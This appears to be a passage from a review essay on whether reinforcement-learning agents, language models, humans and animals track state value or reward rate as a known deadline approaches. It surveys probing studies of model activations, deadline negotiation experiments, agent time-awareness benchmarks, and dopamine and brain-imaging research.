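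This task comes fairly close to the deadline test, although it was designed for another purpose. An agent that makes no mistakes earns 1 every fourth step, a steady rate of 0.25 per step, and every episode ends after 20 steps. Without discounting, its value falls from 5 at the start to 1 just before the last reward. The agent also has a separate value network with its own memory, which could learn to count to 20. Pednekar and colleagues analysed only the network that chooses actions, so it is unknown whether the value estimate fell. A full test would also need one agent that experiences several reward rates, whereas each agent in this study experienced only one.

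The same group later published *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026), a set of cooking tasks for studying timing. In the simplest task, the agent puts an onion in an oven and can take out the soup after a hidden delay of 4 to 24 steps. The reward for a delivery doesn't depend on how well the agent judges the delay. Trying the oven repeatedly from the start would work perfectly, so an agent that waits first has probably learned something about the delay.

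Agents with 125 or more memory units waited longer when the delay was longer, though often not for exactly the right time. They also moved in many different ways while waiting, which suggests that they were not using a fixed routine as a clock. Agents without memory began trying the oven almost at once. An agent can therefore learn a hidden duration even when nothing directly rewards accurate timing. Pednekar and colleagues measured only behaviour in these tests, and the task lacks the steady reward that the deadline test requires, because its reward comes once, at the end.

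These results support Pardo and colleagues' suggestion that an agent could count the steps to a fixed time limit itself, but only for short intervals. The longest interval in the 2019 study was 100 frames, while the time limits are 1,000 steps in pole balancing and 3,600 in the foraging task. Keeping time also affected the reward of the agents in the 2019 study, whereas in pole balancing only the critic's training would encourage the network to keep track of time.

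### Progress signals in robot policies

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, looked for a related signal in π0.5, a large model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. They fitted linear probes to predict the fraction of time remaining in successful runs, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On new successful runs in simulation, the probe accounted for 83 per cent of the variance.

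Much of this information is probably visible in the images. Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to PaliGemma, the image-and-language model on which π0.5 is built. PaliGemma has never learned to act, but the probe still accounted for 69 per cent. Learning to control robots seems to have improved the signal.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used the probe to detect failures. When a robot gets stuck or drops something, the estimated time remaining stops falling as fast as it does in a typical successful run, and a monitor raises an alarm if the gap becomes too large. The probe must be picking up the state of the task to some extent, because a count of elapsed steps would continue at the same pace whether or not the robot was succeeding. The monitor also worked on tasks that had been left out when fitting the probe.

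The progress probe, however, estimates the fraction of a run completed rather than the number of steps left before a deadline. Runs end when the robot completes its task, and the robot isn't told how long it has. If an experimenter gave the robot a visible time limit and changed the limit during a run, a signal of time left should jump but the progress estimate should not.

Value and reward rate are harder to study in this model, because it learned by imitating demonstrations and received no rewards. One could assign a reward of 1 to each success and fit a probe for the resulting discounted value. But in successful runs of similar length, that value would rise steadily as the time remaining fell, so one could predict it from the progress signal alone.

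## Language models: remaining length, expected success and stated deadlines

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a researcher can probe its activations at every step, as with a robot or a game-playing agent. Some of the signals found this way track how much of the answer is left, and others track how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers found these signals without telling the models about any deadline. Other researchers set deadlines but studied the models' behavior rather than their activations.

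### How much of an answer is left

Merzouk and colleagues fitted two linear probes to language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first predicts the total length of the answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The second predicts the number of remaining tokens from the activations at each token of the answer.

A simple baseline is to guess the median every time, which is the best fixed guess. On five sets of ordinary questions, including school mathematics and trivia, the first probe's average error was 57% to 88% of the median's. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the average error was 42 tokens for the probe and 59 for the median.

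Some of that error is unavoidable because the model picks its tokens partly at random, so its answers to the same question vary in length. When Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens on average. They also predicted answer length from the prompt's wording and length alone, with an error of 50.5 tokens. About half of the probe's advantage over the median baseline could therefore come from surface features of the question.

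The second probe must also beat a countdown from the first probe's estimate. For Llama on school mathematics, the average error was 70 tokens for the median, 44 for the countdown and 37 for the second probe. The second probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 combinations and did worse in five. In most cases, then, the activations contain information about the remaining length that was not available at the start.

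As a control, Merzouk and colleagues shuffled the labels within each answer, so that each token was labeled with the number of tokens remaining at another position. A probe fitted to these labels can learn how long an answer is but not how far along it is. Its error was 67.6 tokens, compared with 34.5 for the real probe in the same training run, so most of the real probe's accuracy comes from tracking position in the answer.

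The second probe's estimate can go up, unlike a countdown. In the answers of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the word "Wait" appeared 55 times, usually when the model went back to correct itself. The estimate rose by an average of about 73 tokens at this word, but fell by 0.7 at other tokens at similar points in other answers. This could mean that the model revised its estimate of the work left. However, "Wait" also often precedes a long stretch of text, so the probe may be responding to the word itself, and the comparison cannot rule that out.

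Merzouk and colleagues then added the probe's direction to one layer of Llama while it answered mathematics questions. The average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the sign and size of the added vector, compared with 227 tokens when nothing was added. They did not test a random direction of the same size, so the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

The main limitation for the deadline test is that the model determined when each answer ended. The software cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, but this limit was not in the prompts, and Merzouk and colleagues excluded every answer that reached it because its natural length was unknown. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5 per cent of the answers on school mathematics but 31 to 37.5 per cent on a set of long reasoning problems. The probe therefore predicts when the model will stop on its own, and it might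 not respond at all if the prompt included a limit of 100 remaining tokens.

### Answers that run into a limit

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, studied the kind of answer that Merzouk and colleagues left out. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 problems from a hard mathematics competition, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. The model finished its reasoning on 56.5 per cent of the problems and got 96.5 per cent of those right. It reached the limit on the rest and got 11.5 per cent of them right.

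A second run tested whether linear probes could predict, early in the reasoning, whether the model would finish. Each probe was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random finished attempt above a random unfinished one. Guessing scores 0.5. The probe on the best layer reached 0.61 after 150 tokens. At eight of nine points in the first 300 tokens, a probe of the activations beat one that used only visible features such as repetition. The average difference was 0.035 (p = 0.063), so it could be due to chance.

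Even a much stronger probe would be hard to interpret. The correlation between finishing and being right, calculated from the first run's figures, is 0.86, so a probe for one would also predict the other well. The limit also does not act as a known deadline, because Oladri and colleagues imposed it from outside and describe no message telling the model about it.

### How likely an answer is to be right

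Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied state value more directly in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct final answer and 0 to a wrong one, then trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict this reward from a language model's activations. They trained the network by bootstrapping, as for a critic, with each token as one step.

They next looked for the neurons that mattered most, where a neuron is a single number in a layer's activations. They ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones step by step. The probe still predicted success about as well when less than 1 per cent of the neurons were left. They call these remaining neurons value neurons.

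Before the model began to answer a question, the value neurons' predictions were moderately good, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. A linear probe of the full activations averaged 0.60, and question length alone averaged 0.62. For the smallest model, question length predicted better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The value neurons' figures are also somewhat inflated because they use the best level of pruning in each case. On another set of mathematics problems, the AUC at the end of an answer was mostly above 0.8.

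Xu and colleagues also set the top 1 per cent of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. Averaged over four layers, the results were:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

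In one of these layers, the same intervention lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, but changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall. These neurons are clearly necessary for the model to reason well, but that does not establish that they represent value. Reasoning usually takes more steps than recalling a fact, so general damage has more opportunities to cause an error.

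Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary. They note that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may simply have unusually large activations. They also set four known kinds of influential unit to zero, and none caused as large a drop as the selected neurons did, but they leave a fuller check to future work.

Another result complicates the link to reward. The 7-billion-parameter model had been trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers, so the researchers repeated the search in the base model it came from. The overlap they report implies that about 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent of neurons were the same in both models, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. Much of what the probe uses was therefore present before the reinforcement learning, and could represent how hard the problem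 is.

### Neurons for prediction errors

Xu and colleagues looked for a second group of neurons, which they named after the brain's dopamine neurons, cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the share of correct completions as the value at that point, and the change in value from one paragraph to the next as the reward prediction error. They trained a probe to predict this error, using only paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3.

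A small share of the neurons again did about as well as all of them. In the examples shown, one neuron peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was weaker, with a mean rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of one model. Using the signal to choose between candidate next steps still gave 72.3 per cent correct answers on the mathematics benchmark, averaged over three models, against 66.1 per cent for choosing at random.

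An error signal of this kind should track neither value nor reward rate in a steady task. If each reward arrives as expected, the error stays near zero up to a known deadline, however much reward remains.

### Why this value need not fall

When the only reward comes at the end, value is close to the probability of success, so on average it stays level over the course of an answer. Xu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99999 per token, which makes value rise slightly as the end approaches. A certain success is worth 0.85 with 16,000 tokens to go, the longest answer they allowed, and 0.99 with 1,000 to go. Value could fall near a token limit if the model were running out of room, but that would reflect a growing risk of failure rather than rewards already collected.

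Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, also estimate value from activations, but they define it as a property of the prompt, the average reward over all the answers the model might give. A linear probe predicts this value from activations at the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, plus measures of how uncertain the model was about each token. The label for each answer is the average reward of other answers to the same prompt, so the probe cannot simply learn to predict that answer's own reward.

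The probe is meant to reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning by replacing the usual critic, which can be as large as the language model itself. On one set of mathematics problems, the probe's estimates were closer to the observed success rates than those of a critic of that size. The comparison slightly favours the probe because the probe also had access to the reasoning.

The two definitions of value lead to different predictions over the course of an answer. Value as defined in Xu and colleagues' study should drop when the model makes a mistake, while a prompt's value is the same at every token. If a researcher fitted a probe for prompt value at every token, its output could be constant just because the labels are. Fitting a reward-rate probe at every amount of time left has the same problem.

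Neither study includes a reward rate to compare with value. In a session of many questions worth one point each, the prompt's value would be the expected reward for the current question. State value would also include the points expected from later questions.

### Negotiating against a clock

Language models sometimes behave differently when they can see a deadline approaching. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the manager and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on salary, holidays and other terms within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, so an average message of 93 words took 37 seconds. Both copies knew this rule.

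In one condition, the copies learned the total time only at the start. In the other, each message they received also showed a countdown of the seconds left. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it. The first offers were worth almost the same in both conditions. The odds that a copy accepted an offer were about six times as high with the countdown, after adjustment for the deadline and the value of the offer.

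The model could negotiate well enough when the limit was a number of turns. With limits of five to nine turns, 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. The timed negotiations without a countdown averaged about seven turns, which is within the same range. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the two settings are not perfectly matched, because with a limit on turns the model doesn't have to estimate time or keep messages short.

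The countdown helped some models more than others. It raised the share of deals from 45 to 72 per cent for GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference for one version of Qwen3-8B (31.3 and 31.7 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its results are weak evidence about how it uses time. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant after correction.

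In May 2026 they tested two other explanations for the benefit, with new baselines for each. The percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal was:

| Model | Total time repeated every turn (no countdown / repeated / countdown) | Told to track time itself (no countdown / tracking / countdown) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 / 47.3 / 68.0 | 43.3 / 55.7 / 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 / 6.7 / 23.0 | 1.7 / 35.7 / 23.7 |
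| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 / 16.3 / 28.0 | 16.3 / 14.3 / 35.3 |

No model did as well when the total time was repeated as it did with the countdown, so the countdown does more than remind a model that a limit exists. Asking the model to estimate the time left helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 less, and did not help GPT-5-mini.

### What a change in behaviour leaves open

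A falling value signal could explain the extra deals. Suppose an agent has an offer worth 8,000 points, hopes for one worth 10,000, and earns nothing if it makes no deal. If it still has a 90 per cent chance of the better deal, carrying on is worth 9,000 points on average, so it should refuse the offer. Near the deadline the chance might be 40 per cent, which makes carrying on worth 4,000, so it should accept.

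An agent that accepts any offer above 7,000 in the last minute would make the same choices using only a clock. Another agent might have learned from human text that people settle when someone mentions a deadline. Sehgal and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the countdown with the same reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and the model should act with urgency. The reminder produced more deals than the countdown, even though it gave no information about the time left.

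Behaviour also cannot show whether the agent stores value or computes it when needed. In a task with steady reward, an agent could keep a constant estimate of reward per step and multiply it by the displayed time left only when it has to choose. Its choices would then change near the deadline while its reward-rate signal stayed level. Sehgal and colleagues say their study does not explain the mechanism. They suggest analysing activations where a model decides whether to accept.

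### Do agents know how long they have been working?

A deadline test also requires the language model to keep track of the time left, and recent agents differ widely in how well they manage time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks, such as programming and answering science questions, and asked them to work for set times ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents had access to a clock. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63 per cent of its runs within 5 per cent of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39 per cent, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 only 4 per cent.

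When the request for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Swapping the models changed these ratios much more than swapping the programs that run them as agents.

The agent's score did not depend on keeping to the requested time, so these requests are not the kind of deadline the test needs. Extra time usually did not raise the score either. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep. In such a run, an accurate value signal need not fall steadily until the requested time is up.

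The researchers also asked the agents how long a finished run had taken. With the full record of the session, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other cues to the time, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two agents. Much of the agents' knowledge of elapsed time therefore comes from the text of the session, so a probe for elapsed time could be recovering the latest timestamp.

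A model may use a timestamp poorly even when it can see one. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user later asked about it. They varied the time between the two and asked people whether the agent should look again. A share price goes out of date in minutes, while a published regulation may not change for years. With timestamps, no model scored above 65 per cent for agreement with people's choices, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Without them, the models scored about the same as guessing.

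Other tests use a budget instead of time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe one called BAGEN, which checks whether agents can estimate the resources they still need and whether they warn the user when a task is unlikely to fit the budget. To pass, an agent must have some information about its remaining budget, but it could pass without tracking how much reward that budget will bring.

### A suitable task for a language model

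A session of short, easy questions could provide the steady reward that these studies lack. Each correct answer would earn 1, 2 or 3 points, with the amount fixed within a session and varied between sessions. Before every question, the model would see the amount and the number of questions left. The session would end when no questions were left, and no later answer would count.

Suppose the model gets 90 per cent of the questions right throughout. Without discounting, the quantities discussed above would then separate as follows:

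| Quantity | 40 questions left, 1 point each | 10 left, 1 point each | 10 left, 3 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| State value | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Reward rate per question | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Chance that the current answer is right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Questions left | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Tokens left in the current answer | Short | Short | Short |

Each answer is a separate short reply, so its remaining length does not depend on how much of the session is left. The questions must be equally hard throughout, or expected success will change with the time left.

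Choi and colleagues treat reinforcement learning on reasoning problems as a series of separate prompts, each with one answer and one reward. A model trained that way gains nothing from estimating what it will earn on later questions. For this test, the researcher would need to train the model on the total points from whole sessions, so that value covers all the points still to be earned in the session.

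A language model may also have no critic whose output the researcher can check. GRPO, a widely used training method, replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The researcher could instead offer the model points to end the session early, as in the modified pole task. With 40 questions left at 1 point each, it should accept any offer above about 36 points, and with 10 left, any offer above about 9. If its choices do not change with both the points per question and the number of questions left, there is little reason to look for a value signal that does.

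The display also puts the points per question and the number of questions left in the model's input, so a probe could decode either number as a copy of the input. Varying the wording would make it harder for a probe to rely on particular tokens, but the model might still represent the two numbers without multiplying them. The researcher should therefore look for a signal that is the same for 40 questions at 1 point and 20 questions at 2 points, and test whether changing that signal changes the smallest number of points the model will accept.

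## People and animals with a known time limit

A researcher can show a countdown to a person as easily as to a language model, and people who see one change both their choices and their pace. Evidence about what happens in their brains is harder to get. Brain-imaging studies have given people a known number of decisions, but most research on dopamine, the brain chemical most often linked to reward rate, uses animals and gives them no countdown.

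### Foraging on a battery

In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025), 34 people steered a virtual astronaut around four areas in search of coins. Each area held five boxes. The first box held 8 coins in a rich area and 5 in a poor one, and each later box held one fewer. Some trials had four rich areas, and others had two rich and two poor. A sensor showed players which kind of trial it was, but not which areas were rich.

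A battery bar on the screen showed the time left. A full battery lasted 25 seconds in one half of the experiment and 50 seconds in the other, and it ran down only while the astronaut was inside an area. When it was empty, the trial ended and the next began with a full battery and full areas.

Under the marginal value theorem, the usual benchmark for such a task, a forager should leave a patch once its yield drops to the average reward rate. Simonelli and colleagues could not use the theorem directly because it assumes unlimited time, and their players had a limited time to collect as many coins as possible. Opening another box in the same area took 3.41 seconds on average, and moving to a new area and opening a box there took 6.10. With unlimited time and rich areas, the best plan at these speeds is to open three boxes in each area, for 21 coins every 12.92 seconds. But with 5 seconds left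 on the battery, a player cannot open a box in a new area in time and should stay to open a fourth box.

Simonelli and colleagues therefore replaced the theorem with a decision tree. Each point in the tree specifies the time used so far, the player's current area and what the player knows about the next box in every area. The value of a choice is the coins it brings immediately plus the value of the situation it leads to. If the player doesn't know whether a new area is rich, the calculation averages over the possibilities. They built separate trees for each player, using that player's speeds.

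At the average speeds, the best plan in a rich environment is to take three boxes from each of two areas on the short battery, which earns 42 coins, and three boxes from each of four areas on the long battery, which earns 84. The longer battery therefore doubles the state value at the start of a trial, while the best possible reward rate is 1.68 coins per second on both. A deadline test needs this contrast, although Simonelli and colleagues recorded only behaviour.

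### What the players did

Compared with the short battery, the long battery had these effects:

| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Boxes opened per trial | +5.4 |
| Boxes opened in the first area | +0.6 |
| Areas visited | +0.8 |
| Coins per box | −0.45 |
| Seconds between boxes in the same area | +0.26 |

Some of these changes are unavoidable, since players with more time can open more boxes. The number of boxes opened in the first area is better evidence of strategy. In mixed environments, players with the longer battery opened about 0.8 more boxes in the first area if it was rich, but only 0.3 more if it was poor. Players also moved faster between boxes when they had the short battery. Simonelli and colleagues suggest that they may have been making more effort under time pressure.

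On the short battery, players' coin totals did not differ significantly from the optimal agent's. On the long battery, their totals were lower than the agent's in both rich (p = 0.006) and mixed (p < 0.001) environments. Simonelli and colleagues caution that a shortfall may be harder to detect on the short battery because totals are smaller. In rich environments, players earned about 34 more coins on the long battery than on the short one, compared with 42 more for the best plan at average speeds.

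In mixed environments, players tended to leave a rich first area too early and a poor one too late. The optimal agent chose more extreme plans, such as emptying a rich area or taking a single box from a poor one. It also had all the travel times in advance, while the players had to learn them. The players improved over the 40 trials but still earned less than the agent in the last ten (p = 0.005).

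These results show that people adapt to the length of a time limit, but not how their choices change as the limit approaches, because the analyses compared long batteries with short ones rather than early moments with late ones. A player who chose a faster plan for the whole short-battery half and then ignored the bar could have produced similar results.

Animals face deadlines too, such as nightfall. *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition under Changing Risk* (Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth, 2014) describes how warm-blooded animals pursue small, safe prey during the day but may turn to larger, riskier prey towards evening. The shift is strongest in animals that have not yet eaten enough to survive a cold night. By then, a small, safe meal is of little use to them, though it would have been the better choice at noon.

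### Slow dopamine as a reward-rate signal

Some neurons release dopamine in short bursts, on top of a background level that changes more slowly. In *Tonic dopamine*, Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006) proposed that the background level represents the average reward rate, probably in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. In their model, a rat chooses both an action and how long to spend on it, and the model penalizes lost time in the same way as the lever-pressing example from the first section.

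The model explains why hungry rats do everything faster, including grooming, which brings them no food. Each pellet is worth more to a hungry rat, so its reward rate is higher and it loses more reward during any delay. The same reasoning might explain why Simonelli's players hurried on the short battery, but only if they earned more coins per second there. They may have, since the boxes they opened held more coins on average.

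Niv and colleagues designed the model for tasks that repeat in cycles. The simulated rat maximises a long-run average, regardless of how much time is left in the session. If a rat's hunger and behaviour stay the same, its background dopamine should therefore stay level until the session ends, even if the rat knows when that will be.

The prediction depends on how the brain might compute this average. *Safety out of control* points out that the average reward prediction error equals the average reward rate, so the brain could obtain a reward-rate signal by averaging its dopamine bursts. But this does not work before a known deadline. Without discounting, the prediction errors over any period add up to the rewards received plus the change in value. In a repeating task, value keeps returning to the same level, so over a long period only the rewards matter. Before a known deadline, value falls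 by as much as the animal expects to earn, so the errors add up to zero on average.

An animal that knew the length of its session would have one large prediction error at the start, when it learned that rewards were coming, and after that its prediction errors would average zero. A running average of its dopamine bursts would therefore jump and then decay, even though the reward rate had not changed. So a fall in slow dopamine during such a session would not be enough to show that slow dopamine represents value.

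Drug studies in people give mixed support to the proposal. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when their average reward rate was higher. This link was stronger in people given L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, than in people given a placebo. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested healthy people on two tasks that required effort and concluded that the drug's effect on vigor did not depend on opportunity cost. The proposal remains influential, and a recent review, *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales*, still presents background dopamine as the opportunity cost of time.

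### Dopamine as a value signal

The main rival theory is that dopamine tracks state value. Its best-known evidence is the rise in dopamine as an animal approaches a reward, mentioned in the first section. Lloyd and Dayan describe one such experiment, in which Howe and colleagues had rats run mazes of different lengths. Dopamine reached a similar peak at the goal in long and short mazes, and a higher one when the reward was larger. When a rat paused on the way, its dopamine level still closely matched its distance from the goal.

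A running average of past rewards would not rise before the next reward arrives, so these results fit value better than reward rate. They do not test the deadline prediction, because each run had only one reward, at its end.

An experiment that records only the firing of midbrain dopamine neurons could miss a signal present in dopamine release. According to *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats*, earlier work found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens varied with expected reward, while the firing of these neurons did not change with the probability of reward.

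### Experiments that bear on the dispute

In the regression from *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, prediction error, reward rate and sideways movement each separately influenced dopamine activity. Dopamine may therefore carry several signals at once, in which case evidence for one does not rule out the others.

Another experiment found the opposite of what the reward-rate proposal predicts. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, animals had to time their own licks and tended to lose rewards if they licked too early. Their baseline dopamine signals were lower in periods when they earned more. The paper suggests that this result differs from earlier ones because the tasks favored different strategies. In the earlier tasks, starting quickly brought more chances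 of reward, so slow dopamine might be more closely related to readiness to act than to reward rate.

The same study compared trials with equal lick times and found no difference in baseline dopamine between periods such as the beginning and end of a session. If the animals had known when the session would end, an undiscounted value signal should have fallen over the session. A discounted signal might have changed only shortly before the end.

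The time horizon of a dopamine signal may depend on the part of the brain. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The rats poked their noses into ports for sugar pellets, and the chance of a pellet shifted without warning between 10 and 90 per cent. Each delivery produced a dopamine burst, which was smaller if the rat had recently earned a lot. A short history of rewards best predicted the size of the burst in the dorsolateral striatum, while a much longer history best predicted it in the ventral striatum.

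This task cannot separate value from reward rate, because Mohebi and colleagues used a running average of recent rewards as their measure of what the rat expected. But their results suggest that the brain uses several time horizons in parallel. They reproduced the main features of the rats' responses to reward cues with a neural network that had time constants of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. With steady reward and a known end, values with those time constants would drop to half their plateau about 1.4 seconds, 7 seconds and 12 minutes before the end. A recording from a region with a short horizon could therefore look flat for almost the whole session even if the region tracked value.

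The rats probably did not know when their sessions would end. The experiment with reward cues had 240 trials a day, 15 to 30 seconds apart, so a session lasted roughly an hour and a half. Over 15 days the rats could have learned a session's approximate length, but they had no countdown.

A foraging experiment with mice has a predictable end on a much shorter timescale. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let mice move between two ports. At one, drops of water became less likely the longer a mouse stayed. The other delivered four evenly spaced drops over five seconds in some blocks and ten in others, then stopped. While a mouse was there, its reward rate stayed at 0.8 or 0.4 drops per second as the number of drops left fell from four to zero.

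The last drop was not a true deadline, because the first port had refilled by then and the mouse could go straight back to it, so value need not have fallen towards zero. In addition, the dopamine analysis concerned drops at the first port. Dopamine bursts there were larger late in a visit, when a drop was less likely, and in blocks with a lower overall reward rate. Sutlief and colleagues interpret these bursts as prediction errors.

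Dopamine studies in people often lack the time resolution for a deadline test. In *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability*, Ianni, Eisenberg and colleagues (2023) studied 57 adults who harvested virtual apple trees in blocks of six and a half minutes. People with more available dopamine receptors in parts of the striatum adjusted their leaving decisions more between rich and poor environments. But the brain scans and the foraging were done on different days, typically months apart, so the scans could not show whether any signal changed as a block ran out.

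### Brain imaging with a known number of decisions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Kolling and colleagues used it to scan 18 people as they played 24 blocks of eight choices each. Each choice was between a safer option and a riskier one that offered more points. Players kept the points from a block only if they reached a target, so both their total and the number of choices left mattered.

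Kolling and colleagues defined risk pressure as the points still needed divided by the number of choices left. A player who needs 300 points has a risk pressure of 50 with six choices left, but 150 with two. People generally preferred the safer option, but they took more risks as this pressure rose, even after the analysis accounted for the values of the options.

Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, varied with progress through the block and, independently, with the reward the player could expect at the end. The researchers found no expected-reward signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which many studies link to the value of choices.

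Kolling and colleagues come closest to separating value from time left. Because players received their reward only at the end, its expected size could rise after a lucky outcome and fall after an unlucky one, however many choices were left. But they did not test for a signal of the reward rate players were actually earning. Risk pressure is the rate a player needs to reach the target, and it can rise sharply near the deadline while the rate earned stays the same.

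In a related experiment, described in *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, Korn and Bach (2018) scanned 28 people playing a game in which they had to avoid starving for five days. Each day they could forage, with a chance of gaining or losing energy, or wait and lose one point for certain. They earned money only if they still had energy at the end. The screen did not show the day, but players could easily keep count.

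Suppose a player has two energy points. Foraging gains one point or loses two, and succeeds with a probability of 0.6 in good weather and 0.1 in bad, with both kinds of weather equally likely each day. On the last day, waiting guarantees survival. With two days left and good weather today, waiting leaves one point and forces the player to forage tomorrow, which gives an average survival chance of 0.35. Foraging today gives a chance of 0.6, because a success leaves enough energy to wait tomorrow. The value of having two energy points therefore rises from 0.6 to 1 when the deadline is a day closer.

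People relied mainly on the current chance of foraging success, a simpler guide than the optimal plan. But adding the optimal plan to the model improved its predictions more than adding any other candidate did, and a five-day horizon fitted people's choices better than a shorter one, so they took the remaining days into account at least in part. When the two guides pointed to different choices, people responded about 91 milliseconds faster if they followed the simpler one.

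Activity in parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the regions in Kolling's study, varied with how much better foraging was than waiting under the optimal plan. This difference between the two actions' values can stay constant while both values change. Korn and Bach did not include the number of days left as a separate variable in their main brain analysis. They also ended many blocks early to make the scanning more efficient, so most of the recorded decisions came from the first days.

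None of these experiments found both a signal that fell as the deadline approached and one that stayed level. The imaging tasks paid out only at the end of a block, so there was no reason to expect value to fall steadily, and the dopamine experiments did not give animals a clear deadline.

### Satiety and fatigue

Over a long session, an animal gets fuller and more tired, which can lower both its reward rate and its state value. Suppose a pellet is worth three times as much to a hungry rat as to a full one, a ratio Niv and colleagues use for illustration. If the rat keeps eating at the same pace until it is full, its reward rate falls by two thirds. A reward-rate signal should then fall too, whether or not the rat knows when the session will end. Niv and colleagues' model ignores this gradual change within a session.

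Experiments on satiety show that dopamine responds to such changes. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats have their fill of either food or sucrose solution, then offered them a choice between the two. Dopamine release decreased for the reward they had just consumed, and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that satiety also quickly reduced the dopamine response to a cue for food, without the rats first having to experience the cue followed by the less desirable food.

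Fatigue has a similar effect if it makes each action take more effort, because the reward rate in Niv's model is the reward minus the effort of earning it. A tired animal may also work more slowly and so earn fewer rewards per minute. Rewarding people with points avoids satiety but not fatigue. Simonelli's players spent a median of 48 minutes on the task, but they moved faster between boxes as it went on, so practice seems to have outweighed any fatigue.

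Short, repeated time limits, like the battery in Simonelli's game, can avoid both problems. Fullness and tiredness build up over the whole session, but the time left resets with every trial, so a signal that falls during each trial and recovers at the start of the next is unlikely to reflect either. If the experimenter mixes short and long batteries at random, an animal ten seconds into a trial has either 15 or 40 seconds left but is, on average, equally full and tired either way.
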